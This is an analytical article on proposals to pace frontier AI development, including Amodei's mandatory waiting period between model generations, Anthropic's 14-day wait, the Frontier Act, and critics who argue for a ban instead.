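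The waiting period, the newest idea, is meant to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement, which Amodei says is not yet possible but may be soon. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the process and give people time to study each model before it helps build another.

If building each model requires help from the previous one, a mandatory 90-day wait between models would limit a company to four generations a year, however fast its AI does research. A 60-day wait would allow six. The wait would hardly matter while a new generation takes many months, but it would slow companies sharply if AI cut that to a week or two, which is when humans would most need the extra time.

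Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. This wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the commitment. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrects the proposed speed to 85, a much smaller reduction.

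Häggström assumes that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement took off, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. Six of the waits that Amodei wants Congress to impose would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Both delays would be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. They could also use the new model for safety work, which Anthropic exempts, and safety research sometimes makes models more useful too.

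Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Six weeks is short compared with any of the campaigners' demands, but Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

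### Number, enforcer and penalty

A rule that slows companies down needs a number that they can break, someone to catch them and a penalty. Only one of these proposals comes close to having all three:

| Proposal | Number | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | A perplexity score that he has not chosen | Developers, by mutual commitment | None |
| OpenAI's two principles | None | Not specified | None |
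| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | Anthropic | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days, which a qualified agency could extend | Government, with independent testers and evaluators | Government could block an unsafe model, and companies would remain liable for harm |

For comparison, the Frontier Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, focuses much more on enforcement than on numerical limits. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that refused to comply would face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But an official who had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent would probably act late. A fixed waiting period avoids this problem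 because it applies whether or not anyone can show that a particular model is dangerous.

The voluntary measures depend heavily on the embedded evaluators, who could at least report a broken promise. In October, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but says the companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it takes seriously.

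Any federal law would face opposition from President Trump, who responded to the September essay by calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". After the midterms, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to forty House Republicans.

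### Whom pacing would suit

Many people suspect that companies ask for regulation because it would benefit them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that large firms would write rules only they can afford to follow, shutting everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from his description of Amodei's plan. He also complains that Amodei, who says plenty about aligning AI, doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it.

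The charge is plausible for audits and risk reports, which cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would restrict the leading companies and might give those behind them time to catch up. Trump has made nearly the opposite argument, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

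Companies might also want weak rules to avoid strong ones. A firm facing a bill to ban its main project has an obvious reason to propose a 60-day wait instead. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* pointed out that both companies had a great deal of money at stake in September, when they were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei published his proposals.

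The proposals may still be sincere despite these motives, and the companies have made some real sacrifices. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September, and Anthropic delayed its next one. But each company chose how much to sacrifice, and outsiders cannot tell how much longer either would have waited if safety had been its only concern.

The companies mainly reply that they would be more cautious if they could count on others to be. OpenAI says it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would allow a firm to be careful without falling behind its competitors. A company that delays a model for two months may lose customers to its competitors unless they delay theirs for just as long.

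Google's releases give the argument some support. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back. A company that believes its caution only gives the lead to a less careful rival can persuade itself that abandoning caution is safer.

The argument supports binding rules far better than voluntary ones, because a voluntary standard leaves each firm with the same incentive to cheat. Voluntary pacing may also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Soon afterwards, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, by the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), advised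 companies on the problem. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind developers in China or anyone who improves a model that is free to download.

### Pacing or prohibition

Campaigners for a ban have the more basic objection that slowing down is not enough. Miotti, of ControlAI, wrote in response to the September essay that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Häggström likewise says that the driver near the canyon has to stop the car. Representative Casar replied to Amodei's November proposals that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

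The value of pacing depends on what people learn in the time it gains, as with Kokotajlo's proposal to spread development over a decade. A couple of extra years might be enough if researchers can solve alignment by studying today's models, but not if the work will take several generations, as MIRI thinks possible.

Miotti's objection is strongest against a delay that ends automatically. Unless an agency extends it, a 90-day wait ends whether or not anyone has understood the new model. The objection applies less easily to OpenAI's thresholds and the last of Amodei's five principles, which would both hold a company back until it met a safety requirement. A strict enough requirement would prevent superintelligence for as long as a ban would. Campaigners can still reasonably distrust a requirement that the companies help to write, particularly when nobody has yet proposed what it should be.

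Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The fear of authoritarian states would largely disappear if China joined a pause and inspectors could verify it, so thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would then support one.

The benefits of AI would still count against a pause. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks a long halt to AI would cause many such deaths. Miotti answers that a ban on superintelligence would leave other AI free to advance science. This answer works if systems short of superintelligence can find most of the cures. Pachocki also argues for continuing because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. In a passage from early September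 quoted by Willison (2026), he calls this the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

The disagreement is then mostly about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this was possible, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence would change his mind, and according to him, competition puts a company that stops alone at a disadvantage.
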